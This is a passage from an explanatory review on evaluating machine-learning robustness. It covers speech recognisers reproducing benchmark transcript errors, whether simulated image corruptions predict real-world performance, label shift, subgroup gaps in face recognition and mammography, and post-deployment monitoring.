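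Researchers at the voice AI company Hume AI found 1,113 likely errors in the reference transcripts by looking for places where four recognisers all disagreed with the reference in the same way. They counted how often each model reproduced these errors. The six models with the lowest word error rates (WERs), between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of them, while models with WERs of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. Since the errors affect about 3% of the reference words, reproducing 30% of them instead of 2% would lower a model's WER by roughly 0.8 points, which is more than the gap between the two groups.

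These models can recognize the missing words. When Lebryk and colleagues played only the opening courtesy, the six top models transcribed it 67% to 100% of the time. When they played the whole recording, five of the six never transcribed it, and the other did so 6% of the time. One model, Cohere-Transcribe, reproduced 30% of the benchmark's errors on the original recordings but 6% after eight seconds of unrelated conversation were added to the end of each. The sound of the whole recording evidently affects whether the model reproduces the benchmark's errors.

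Two other tests gave similar but less clear results. Eight of the 11 models matched the reference's choice between spellings such as "anyone" and "any one" more often than expected by chance, although the two sound identical. When the researchers silenced spoken numbers in LibriSpeech, a benchmark of audiobooks, the top models still wrote the exact number up to about 40% of the time. Context must explain much of that, because the rates were only slightly lower on new recordings.

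It is unclear how the models learned this. On parliamentary recordings from June 2026, made after all the models had finished training, Cohere-Transcribe reproduced 12% of the reference errors, down from 30%. But the rate for another model, Phi-4, stayed at about 19%, and Whisper's rose from 2% to 7%. Some of the behaviour may therefore come from a general tendency to tidy up speech. In a public version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, but the models did not reproduce more errors for those speakers.

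Lebryk and colleagues then added noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, which had little effect on overall WER. The rate at which models reproduced the errors fell from 22% to 3% for Canary-Qwen, from 17% to 4% for Parakeet and from 20% to 7% for Higgs. It stayed at 29% for Cohere-Transcribe, and Granite and Phi-4 also kept reproducing them.

Adding noise to a benchmark that models have already learned therefore does not turn it into a new test. Cohere-Transcribe still gets credit for reproducing errors in the reference transcripts when the recording is noisy, so its WER in noise is too low. Canary-Qwen gets most of that credit only on clean recordings. Its WER would rise by about 0.6 points in noise even if it recognized every word equally well, so it looks more sensitive to noise than it is. Subtracting clean WER from noisy WER, as *Speech Robust Bench* does, would not correct for this.

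A fairer noise test starts with new speakers and carefully checked transcripts, and adds the noise afterwards. Lebryk and colleagues recommend keeping the main test recordings private so that developers can't train or tune their models on them.

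## Whether simulated corruptions predict real-world performance

Even with new speakers and carefully checked transcripts, a noise test still uses noise that a program has mixed in. People run tests with simulated corruptions to find out how a model will cope with a real café or foggy road, which assumes that the results carry over to real conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich relied on this assumption when they wrote that progress on ImageNet-C "should indicate general robustness gains", because its corruptions are diverse and numerous.

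Using simulated corruptions to predict real-world performance can involve three assumptions. The first is that simulated damage affects a model in much the same way as real damage, so that a model tested on street photographs with added haze would do about as well in real fog. The second is that the corruptions in the test represent what happens in use. The third and most ambitious is that a model that withstands these corruptions will also withstand changes that nobody simulated, such as the shop fronts of a country absent from its training data. Each assumption can fail separately. A realistic fog test is useless for a model used in a warehouse, and a model that copes with real fog and blur may still not recognise a French pharmacy.

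Some uses of a test also require stronger assumptions than others. A buyer choosing between two models only needs the test to rank them correctly, but a developer deciding whether a car may drive in fog needs the actual error rate. Most of the evidence concerns whether tests rank models correctly.

### Effective robustness

A model that is better at recognising objects tends to do better on every test, simulated or real. Scores on the two kinds of test can therefore rise together even if training against simulated damage doesn't help with real damage. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses a score that adjusts for this.

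In their example, one model falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on shifted data, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on both sets but loses 14 points instead of 5. Effective robustness compares each model with ordinary models that have the same standard accuracy:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test set, $\text{acc}_2(f)$ is its accuracy on the shifted data, and $\beta(x)$ is the accuracy on the shifted data expected of an ordinary model with standard accuracy $x$. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard set usually score 70% on the shifted data, and those that score 90% usually score 82%. The first model's effective robustness is then 75 − 70 = 5 points, and the second's is 76 − 82 = −6 points.

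Effective robustness depends heavily on the baseline, which is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same clean accuracy usually reach on the shifted data. If ordinary models with 90% clean accuracy usually scored 73% on the shifted data, a model that dropped 14 points, from 90% to 76%, would have an effective robustness of 3 points. Relative mCE also accounts for clean performance, but it subtracts a model's clean error from its error on corrupted data instead of comparing the model with others of similar clean accuracy.

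Taori and colleagues estimated the baseline from 78 models with ordinary ImageNet training. They fitted a straight line after rescaling both accuracies:

$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)}=a\ln\frac{x}{1-x}+b$$

The fit determines $a$ and $b$. The rescaling stretches the ends of the range, where a one-point change in accuracy matters more. For example, going from 98% to 99% halves the errors. The line fitted almost perfectly on ImageNetV2, a test set other researchers built by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure.

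Like relative mCE, effective robustness is a poor basis for choosing a model. On one test with video frames, for example, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate than a ResNet-50 without that training.

### Real blur and real weather

Simulated blur seems to be a good guide to which models handle real blur best. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, searched the photo site Flickr for object names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs. They tested ResNet-50s with different training on these and on ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur:

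| Training | Error on simulated blur (%) | Error on real blur (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65 | 58.7 |
| Adversarial | 74 | 71.6 |
| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 45 | 51.7 |

The order is almost the same in both columns, but the improvements differ in size. Combining AugMix and DeepAugment reduced error by 20 percentage points on simulated blur but only 7 on real blur. Better recognition in general does not explain the 7-point improvement, because the combined training slightly raised the error on clean photographs, from 23.9% to 24.2%. The real blurry photographs have no sharp versions for comparison, so nobody can tell how much the blur itself reduced accuracy.

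The evidence on weather is more mixed. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They compared the models' scores on Cityscapes images that had simulated damage at severity 3 with their scores on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

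| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation between models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |

The squared correlation, which is the share of the differences between models that a straight line accounts for, is about 75% for snow but only 12% for fog. Simulated frost, which lays a partly transparent picture of frost over the photograph, predicted performance in real fog much better than simulated fog did. The weak result for night is less surprising, since a brightness filter does not add headlights or the camera noise that comes with low light.

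Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that researchers don't need to photograph real conditions. This goes too far, given their own results for fog and night. The correlations are also between raw scores, so some of the agreement probably arises because better models do better on everything. Comparing effective robustness would have been a stricter test.

Making simulated corruptions look more realistic may not make them better at predicting real-world performance. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, adjusts its simulated rain and snow to match labelled photographs of real weather. Every severity level must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real photographs on two measurements of appearance for each type of weather. The paper notes that this does not establish whether models would rank the same way in real weather. In the experiment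 by Agnihotri and colleagues, simulated snow predicted performance well even though it looked different from real snow to the human eye.

### Photographs taken with a real camera

A program that corrupts a finished photograph does not reproduce most of what happens inside a camera. The sensor turns light into an electrical signal, and the camera's software then reduces noise and adjusts the colours before saving the picture. Real sensor noise is therefore present before noise reduction, whereas ImageNet-C adds its noise afterwards. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2019) describes further differences. Real noise mixes several types and is stronger in dark areas, and the blur from a real lens varies across the picture.

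Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, built the ImageNet-ES dataset to study damage that arises in the camera. They displayed 2,000 photographs from a 200-class subset of ImageNet on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen 202,000 times. They switched two ceiling lamps on and off and varied the shutter speed, the aperture (the size of the lens opening) and the ISO (the sensor's sensitivity). For the test half of the dataset, they captured each of 1,000 photographs with 27 manual settings and five automatic exposures under each lighting condition.

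The manual settings range from 1/1000 to 1/4 of a second for shutter speed and from f/16 to f/5 for aperture. The brightest combination lets in about 2,500 times as much light as the darkest. Some of the pictures have lost the details needed to recognise anything, so no model could get a perfect score.

Baek and colleagues then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways and tested it on the same 200 classes of ImageNet, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES. These are four of the results:

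| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-ES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple colour edits | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Simple edits, AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Simple edits and camera pictures | 85.8 | 51.4 | 54.5 |
| All of these | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Adding AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy on the simulated damage in ImageNet-C by 5.7 points and lowered it on the camera pictures in ImageNet-ES by 1.3. The drop is small and, with one result per method, could be chance, but the camera pictures clearly showed no comparable gain. Training on camera pictures added more than 4 points on ImageNet-ES and hardly changed the ImageNet-C score. Those training pictures came from the same camera and screen as the test pictures, so the network had already been trained on this kind of damage.

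Another comparison in the same paper is more favourable to training on simulated damage. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment averaged 61.4% over the manual settings, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. But according to the paper, the better network had also trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger set of labelled photographs, so the extra data may explain the difference.

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES don't contain matching versions of the same damage either. ImageNet-C includes snow and JPEG compression, while ImageNet-ES varies only light and camera settings. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether ImageNet-C's average predicts performance with a badly set camera than of whether, for example, simulated noise resembles real noise.

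Baek and colleagues acknowledge that photographing a screen also has drawbacks. A screen gives off its own light, and a flat picture casts no shadows. With automatic exposure, which most people use, the ordinary ResNet-50 got only 32.2% right, well below its average over the manual settings. A bright screen in a dark room may have caused the camera to set the wrong exposure, in which case accuracy would be higher with real objects.

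Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) built a later dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, for *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*. It contains 192,000 photographs, taken under six lighting conditions, of objects that give off no light of their own. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) explains that these objects were printed pictures and considers them more realistic under room lighting. Baek, Han and colleagues used the dataset mainly to test a method that chooses camera settings to suit a particular model, so it has not yet been used to establish how well simulated damage stands in for real damage.

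A company with its own camera can compare simulated and real blur more directly. It could photograph 300 parcel labels in focus, photograph them again slightly out of focus, and use a program to blur the sharp pictures by the same amount. If the model misreads mostly the same labels in both blurred sets, the simulation is good enough for that camera and fault. The company could then use the simulation to test the model on thousands of other labels.

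### The choice of corruptions

Even realistic simulated corruptions may not be the ones a model meets in practice. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) found that studies often did not examine how likely their simulated corruptions were to occur. Of the methods it reviewed, 25 had been tested on sensor faults such as noise, 9 on conditions such as lighting and rain, and only 7 on faults such as compression. Noise may be popular partly because it is easy to program, but almost every photograph on the web has been compressed.

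A test can include many different corruptions without representing real-world conditions. *CrowdCC* compared how models ranked under each of its corruptions to check whether any corruptions were redundant. Only eight of the 253 pairs of corruptions produced rankings with a correlation of 0.8 or more. The corruptions evidently test different things, but some may never occur in images from a crowd camera.

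Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoboStressBench* that the usual corruptions, such as noise, pixelation and simulated blur, only partly reflect what makes a scene hard for a robot to see. They list 16 kinds of difficulty, grouped by whether they come from an object's material, the viewpoint, the lighting or the arrangement of objects. For example, a household robot may have to find a transparent cup or a tool half hidden under a cloth. ImageNet-C's corruptions include some changes in lighting but don't simulate transparency or partly hidden objects.

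### From corruptions to other changes

Taori and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether corruption robustness carries over to real-world performance. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, including many simulated corruptions and adversarial attacks. They also used seven natural distribution shifts, including ImageNetV2, several tests based on video frames, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

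"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" reports little or no transfer of robustness from simulated to natural shifts. Among models with special training or extra data, average accuracy on corrupted images had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for about 6% of the variance. The correlation for accuracy under adversarial attack was −0.05. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average, but training a model on them gave it little effective robustness on new collections of photographs.

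The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data, but the gains were small and uneven. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, while one trained on 300 million Google pictures had −0.23. In the best case, extra data reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. These results cover the image classifiers of 2020, before models trained on captioned web pictures became common.

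ImageNetV2 is a demanding test because its pictures are mostly ordinary photographs, which learning to ignore noise would not obviously help with. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore tried other real changes. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet's objects, AugMix and DeepAugment together cut a ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 53.2%. Taori and colleagues agree that the gain is substantial and put the effective robustness at 11.2 points.

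The gains did not extend to changes in country or in how objects were photographed. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained networks to recognise types of business from Google StreetView pictures taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error rate of 27.2% on new pictures from those countries and 56.7% on pictures from France. None of four training methods brought the French figure below 55.4%. The methods also helped little when the size and position of clothes in photographs changed. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that their methods help mainly with changes in texture, which would explain why they work on blur and paintings but not on French buildings.

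The two groups therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues call their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. That is fair for blur, but not for images taken in a different country.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested whether a better selection of corruptions would predict real-world performance more accurately. They sorted 40 corruptions into six groups, so that training on one corruption tends to help with others in its group. They then drew 1,000 random selections of each design and compared how much accuracy 21 models lost on these selections with how much the same models lost on five natural test sets.

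| Selection | Number of corruptions | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Three from each of two groups | 6 | 0.668 |
| One from each of six groups | 6 | 0.716 |
| Three from each of four groups | 12 | 0.720 |
| Two from each of six groups | 12 | 0.740 |
| Three from each of six groups | 18 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 0.702 |

Selections of corruptions were more predictive when they covered more groups and included more corruptions. When a few groups dominated a selection of 12 corruptions, the correlation fell from 0.740 to as little as 0.680. Laugros and colleagues describe some selections as much more predictive than others. On average, the advantage over ImageNet-C is modest, but it is larger for ImageNet-R, where the correlation was 0.707, compared with 0.565 for ImageNet-C. For ImageNetV2, ImageNet-C was the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.857 against 0.785.

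That 0.857 is much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for almost the same comparison, probably because the two studies used different measures. Laugros and colleagues correlated drops in accuracy, and a generally better model tends to lose less on both tests. Taori and colleagues used effective robustness, which removes the part of performance that standard accuracy predicts. Laugros and colleagues say that their models had comparable standard accuracies, but the models range from the small ResNet-18 to a far larger ResNeXt-101. If the difference in measures does explain the gap, a corruption score can help a buyer pick the better model, but much of the score reflects general accuracy, which the ordinary test set already measures.

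Text models may behave similarly. Taori and colleagues cite research on one-word substitutions in which robustness to artificial changes carried over to natural ones only to a limited extent.

### Models trained on web data

The best-known exception to the 2020 results is CLIP, which learned from web pictures and their captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced it, reports high effective robustness on natural shifts. But after the researchers adapted CLIP specifically to ImageNet, its effective robustness fell to about that of the best earlier models.

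The variety of CLIP's training data seems to affect its effective robustness more than the amount does. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. The filtering experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues supports this, because filtering changed CLIP's effective robustness on drawings and paintings but barely changed it on photographs.

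Effective robustness can overstate how robust such models are, however. The baseline comes from networks trained on ImageNet, while CLIP was trained on different images. Suppose a web-trained model scores 75% on ImageNet and 88% on images like those it was trained on. A baseline that uses only the 75% may predict too low an accuracy on a third set of images. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) proposes predicting the shifted accuracy from several standard test sets, chosen to cover the training data of all the models being compared. With this baseline, the advantage of models like CLIP shrinks.

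A model can also be robust to natural shifts without being robust in other ways. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP did better than standard ImageNet models under natural shifts but generally not on the benchmark's other tests. Tests on natural photographs and tests on corrupted images therefore cannot replace each other.

Newer models often do well on the usual corruptions. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many of them, presumably because the training data contain similar damage. The paper concentrates on those that still cause trouble, including noise, blur and snow. Li and colleagues built LAION-C because models were already familiar with the usual corruptions.

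These models also seem to handle real camera damage better. In the ImageNet-ES experiments, DINOv2-b, which was trained on 142 million images, averaged 73.9% accuracy over the manual settings. SwinV2-B, a network of about the same size trained only on ImageNet, averaged 65.6%. The two were much closer on the original photographs, at 93.6% and 92.0%. Their training methods also differed, so the extra data may not explain the whole gap.

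Results on other real data are less encouraging. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that large pretrained models did well when researchers controlled the shift, but often did worse on real collections of wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue slides. The controlled shifts mainly used simple shapes and celebrity faces rather than noise or blur, so this is only indirect evidence about corruption tests.

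Wu and colleagues tested 16 vision-language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1. For part of the benchmark they took ordinary pictures and edited them to add difficulties such as glare or an obstruction, which allowed them to ask the same questions before and after. These are the results they give for five families of open models:

| Model family | Original pictures (%) | Edited pictures (%) |
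|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3 | 40.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Molmo2 | 12.2 | 11.5 |

Qwen3.6 was the most accurate on both sets, but its accuracy fell the most, by 24 points. The accuracy of InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 fell by almost nothing, but they answered only about a tenth of the questions correctly to begin with. The edited pictures are also a simulation, though a more elaborate one than a blur filter, and the real photographs elsewhere in the benchmark have no untouched versions for comparison.

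Wu and colleagues did not check whether the models' scores on ordinary corruptions predicted these losses. No published study seems to have tested the leading models of late 2026 the way Taori and colleagues tested the classifiers of 2020. Such a study would need simulated and real versions of the same damage, and a fair baseline for models whose training data only their developers have seen.

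## Real-world changes that corruption tests leave out

Even perfectly simulated fog, added to photographs of German streets, would not change which streets, cars and people they show. The labels and the share of photographs with a pedestrian would also stay the same. Such a test covers only covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answers do not, and only the kinds that a filter can produce. A model in use also has to handle new places, people and kinds of object, and sometimes the rules about what counts as a right answer change.

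### Label shift

In label shift, the proportion of each label, $P(y)$, changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained when the disease is rare and used when it is common.

The opposite case, in which positive cases become rarer, can make a good detector almost useless. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it finds 90% of the positive cases, and 90% specificity, meaning that it correctly clears 90% of the negative ones. Here is what happens with 1,000 cases:

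| | 20% positive | 1% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 200 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 9 |
| False alarms | 80 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 69% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

No image has become any harder to read. There are just many more negative cases to cause false alarms and fewer positive ones to find. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because it is 90% in both columns. In general, the share of alarms that are correct, called the positive predictive value (PPV), is

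$$\text{PPV}=\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+(1-c)(1-p)}$$

where $s$ is sensitivity, $c$ is specificity and $p$ is the share of cases that are positive.

Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, used real images to measure how the share of correct alarms falls when positive cases are rarer. Eleven teams wrote programs to find early signs of cancer in pictures of the oesophagus. The hidden test set had 3,232 positive pictures and 23,176 negative ones, so about 12% were positive. At a threshold that found 90% of the positive pictures, 32% of the best program's alarms were correct. The organisers then resampled the pictures to give one positive for every 100 negatives, which is closer to what they expect in routine check-ups, and the share of correct alarms fell to 3.5%. The program and the source of the pictures were the same both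 times, so a corruption test could not have revealed this drop.

### New rules, new people and new categories

In concept drift, also called concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. One cause is a change in diagnostic criteria, according to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026). Suppose doctors investigate lung nodules of 8 mm or more, and a new guideline lowers the limit to 6 mm. The right label for the same scan of a 7 mm nodule changes from "don't investigate" to "investigate". A blurred copy of an old test set keeps the old labels, so answers that follow the outdated guideline would still be scored as correct.

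A subgroup change is a change in the mix of people, places or things that the inputs come from. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 95% of requests right for most callers but only 60% for callers with a certain accent. If 2% of callers have that accent, overall accuracy is 94.3%. If the company expands into a region where 40% have it, accuracy there falls to 81%. Adding café noise to the old recordings would not reveal this drop, because the share of callers with that accent would still be 2%.

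An average can hide poor performance on a subgroup. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) tested the face-recognition software that British police use to search about 19 million custody photographs. When the right person was in the database, the software found them in over 99% of searches at the setting police use, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). In some circumstances, however, it was more likely to wrongly include people from certain demographic groups. The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) reports that, at a lower setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Testing the software on blurred photographs would not reveal this gap unless the tester also separated the results by group.

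Corruption tests alter the inputs in an existing test set, so they don't add new categories. New categories are a problem for any model with a fixed list of labels. For example, a wildlife classifier with 181 animal labels and one "empty" label has to assign one of them even to an animal that isn't on the list.

### A new hospital and new camera sites

The best-known collection of natural shifts is *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), which contains ten datasets. In one, the model classifies small images of lymph node tissue by whether they show a tumour. The images come from five Dutch hospitals, with ten slides from each. Koh and colleagues trained a network on images from three of the hospitals, used the fourth to choose the settings, and tested it on the fifth, whose images looked the most different.

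The network was right on 93.2% of new images from the training hospitals, 84.9% from the fourth hospital and 70.3% from the fifth. The first figure may be slightly high because those images came from the same slides as the training images. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. This suggests that at least 11.9 points of the loss came from the network's unfamiliarity with that hospital's images, rather than from the images being harder.

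A corruption test could have revealed much of this loss if it had simulated differences in staining. Hospitals stain tissue with dyes before they photograph it, and differences in staining are the main source of variation in this dataset. Tests with snow or motion blur would probably have revealed very little. Koh and colleagues cite work on a similar dataset in which training with simulated staining differences closed the gap between hospitals. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the 23 points a staining test would have predicted for this network.

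*A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (2026) tests 306 models that look for a genetic feature of tumours under four simulated staining conditions. The changes in staining affected the most sensitive model about 11 times as much as the least sensitive one, and performance on the original slides only weakly predicted robustness. Newer pathology models do much better than the WILDS network. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports starting scores of 95.5% and 97.6% for two of them on images from the same family of datasets, though the test design differed.

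Another WILDS dataset has 203,029 photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras. Koh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs from 243 of the cameras and tested it on 48 others. They used macro F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines false alarms and missed animals for each species and weights every species equally. The score fell from 47.0 on new photographs from the training cameras to 31.0 on the other 48. Accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%, perhaps because it depends mostly on common animals and empty photographs.

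Corruption tests would probably have revealed less of this loss. The new sites differ in lighting and colour, which software can imitate, but also in vegetation, camera angle and the mix of species. A network that has learned to associate a certain bird with a certain tree will still benefit from that association on a foggy copy of the same photograph. Koh and colleagues did not separate these causes, so the share due to lighting is unknown. They also removed test photographs of species absent from the training set, so even this test leaves out new categories.

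Not every new site causes losses this large. Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which performance dropped a lot, and they also list some on which it did not, including one of street scenes from different places.

### Breast screening in London

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's program for reading mammograms at 12 screening sites in London. The program read 9,266 cases in the winter of 2023–24, but its answers did not affect anyone's care. It gives each case a score and flags those above a threshold, which the researchers had chosen using data from around 2016.

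In about the first two weeks, the program flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The program still ranked the images as well as before, with an AUC (the chance that it scores a random cancer case above a random healthy one) of 0.98 in both the old and new data. The problem was the threshold above which it flagged a woman. For example, if a new machine adds 10 points to every score, the ranking stays the same, but a healthy woman who used to score 45 now scores 55 and crosses a threshold of 50.

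Newer X-ray machines were one likely reason the program flagged too many women. In the older data, it flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. The human readers had also become more selective, which widened the gap between them and the program, and the mix of cases varied from week to week. After the researchers raised the threshold, the program flagged 6.7% of women at one service and 10% at the other, while the first reader flagged 4.7% at both. Only the first service met the researchers' target of keeping the program within 2 percentage points of the reader.

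A test with altered contrast or sharpness might have shown that the number of flagged women was unstable, if the tester had kept the threshold fixed and looked at more than AUC. The tester could not have predicted the effect of the new machines without some of their images to imitate, and the test would not have included the changes in readers and patients. Kelly and colleagues do not say how much each cause contributed, so the share that a corruption test could have revealed is unknown.

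Changing the threshold doesn't always solve the problem. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial program on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. With one threshold for all machines, it flagged 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens images and 65.7% on Philips images. A separate threshold for the Philips machine raised its figure only to 77.1%. The Philips group had just 35 cancers, so both of its figures are rough.

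### What new data and field trials can detect

Labelled data from new sites and later dates can reveal a drop in performance from any of these causes, including concept drift if the people labelling the data follow the current rules. One new site is not enough, because accuracy can vary widely between sites. In the tissue experiment, it was about 85% at the fourth hospital and 70% at the fifth. New data also rarely show why a model did worse, or whether the new cases are harder for any model.

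Testers can break results down by subgroup without further testing if they have recorded the groups and have enough cases in each. On a WILDS dataset of online comments, a classifier labeled 92.2% of comments correctly on average but only 56.0% in the worst group. The groups depended on which identities a comment mentioned and whether it was toxic. Such comparisons need many more examples when the outcome is rare. Kelly and colleagues estimate that they would need 150 to 200 cancers per subgroup, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, to measure a difference to within 5 points. Their largest study had only 21 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity. Testers also cannot use a breakdown to find a weakness in a group that nobody recorded.

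Field trials include the people who use the model. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and did not call back more women for further tests. No test on stored images could have measured this difference, because it depends on how radiologists respond to the program. The radiologists chose when to use the program, so some of the difference may come from their choices. A trial also covers only the conditions that occur during it.

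### Monitoring after release

Monitoring means continuing to measure a model while people use it, which can detect changes that happen after trials have ended. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, calls monitoring necessary because most tests before release take place in controlled settings. Only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US regulator had a monitoring plan, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025).

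Comparing a deployed model's predictions with outcomes works best when the outcomes arrive soon. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score to predict which of more than 5 million patients will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) compared the score's predictions with what happened. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. Over the same period, the share among all patients fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. If the score's sensitivity and false positive rate had not changed, this overall fall alone would have lowered the 18.3% to about 15%, so most of the decline looks like label shift.

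Often the right answers arrive late or never. Kelly and colleagues needed up to 39 months of follow-up to establish which women in their older data had cancer, so in London they watched the share of flagged women instead. Such a substitute can be ambiguous. For the detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity, the share of cases that cause an alarm is

$$a=0.9p+0.1(1-p)$$

If the alarm rate $a$ is 18%, then the share of positive cases $p$ is 10%. But if only 1% of cases were positive, a detector whose specificity had dropped to about 83% would also raise alarms in 18% of cases, so the alarm rate alone isn't enough to tell an outbreak from a badly adjusted scanner.

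Developers can also watch for changes in the inputs, but *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes these changes as only weakly related to losses in performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out that some changes are harmless and cause false alarms. In concept drift, the inputs may not change at all.

The most direct remedy is to have people check a random sample. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists reread some of the X-rays that a program has reported as normal without a radiologist, since users report too few errors on their own. If errors are rare, the sample has to be large.

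### What corruption tests still do better

In London, the machines, the readers and the patients all changed between the two sets of data. In a corruption test, a tester can instead change one thing at a time, for example by reducing only the contrast of the same mammograms, and see which answers change. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, although they built WILDS because artificial shifts are not enough.

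Corruption tests also make rare conditions much easier to test, because developers don't have to wait for them to occur. Developers get the results before release, when a failure can't harm anyone.

A tester can then combine the result with the proportion of positive cases expected in use. Suppose blur lowers the detector's specificity from 90% to 80% and leaves its sensitivity unchanged. If 20% of cases are positive, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 69% to 53%. If 1% are positive, it falls from 8% to 4%, so users get about twice as many alarms for each real case. The calculation requires only the blurred test set and an estimate of how common positive cases will be.
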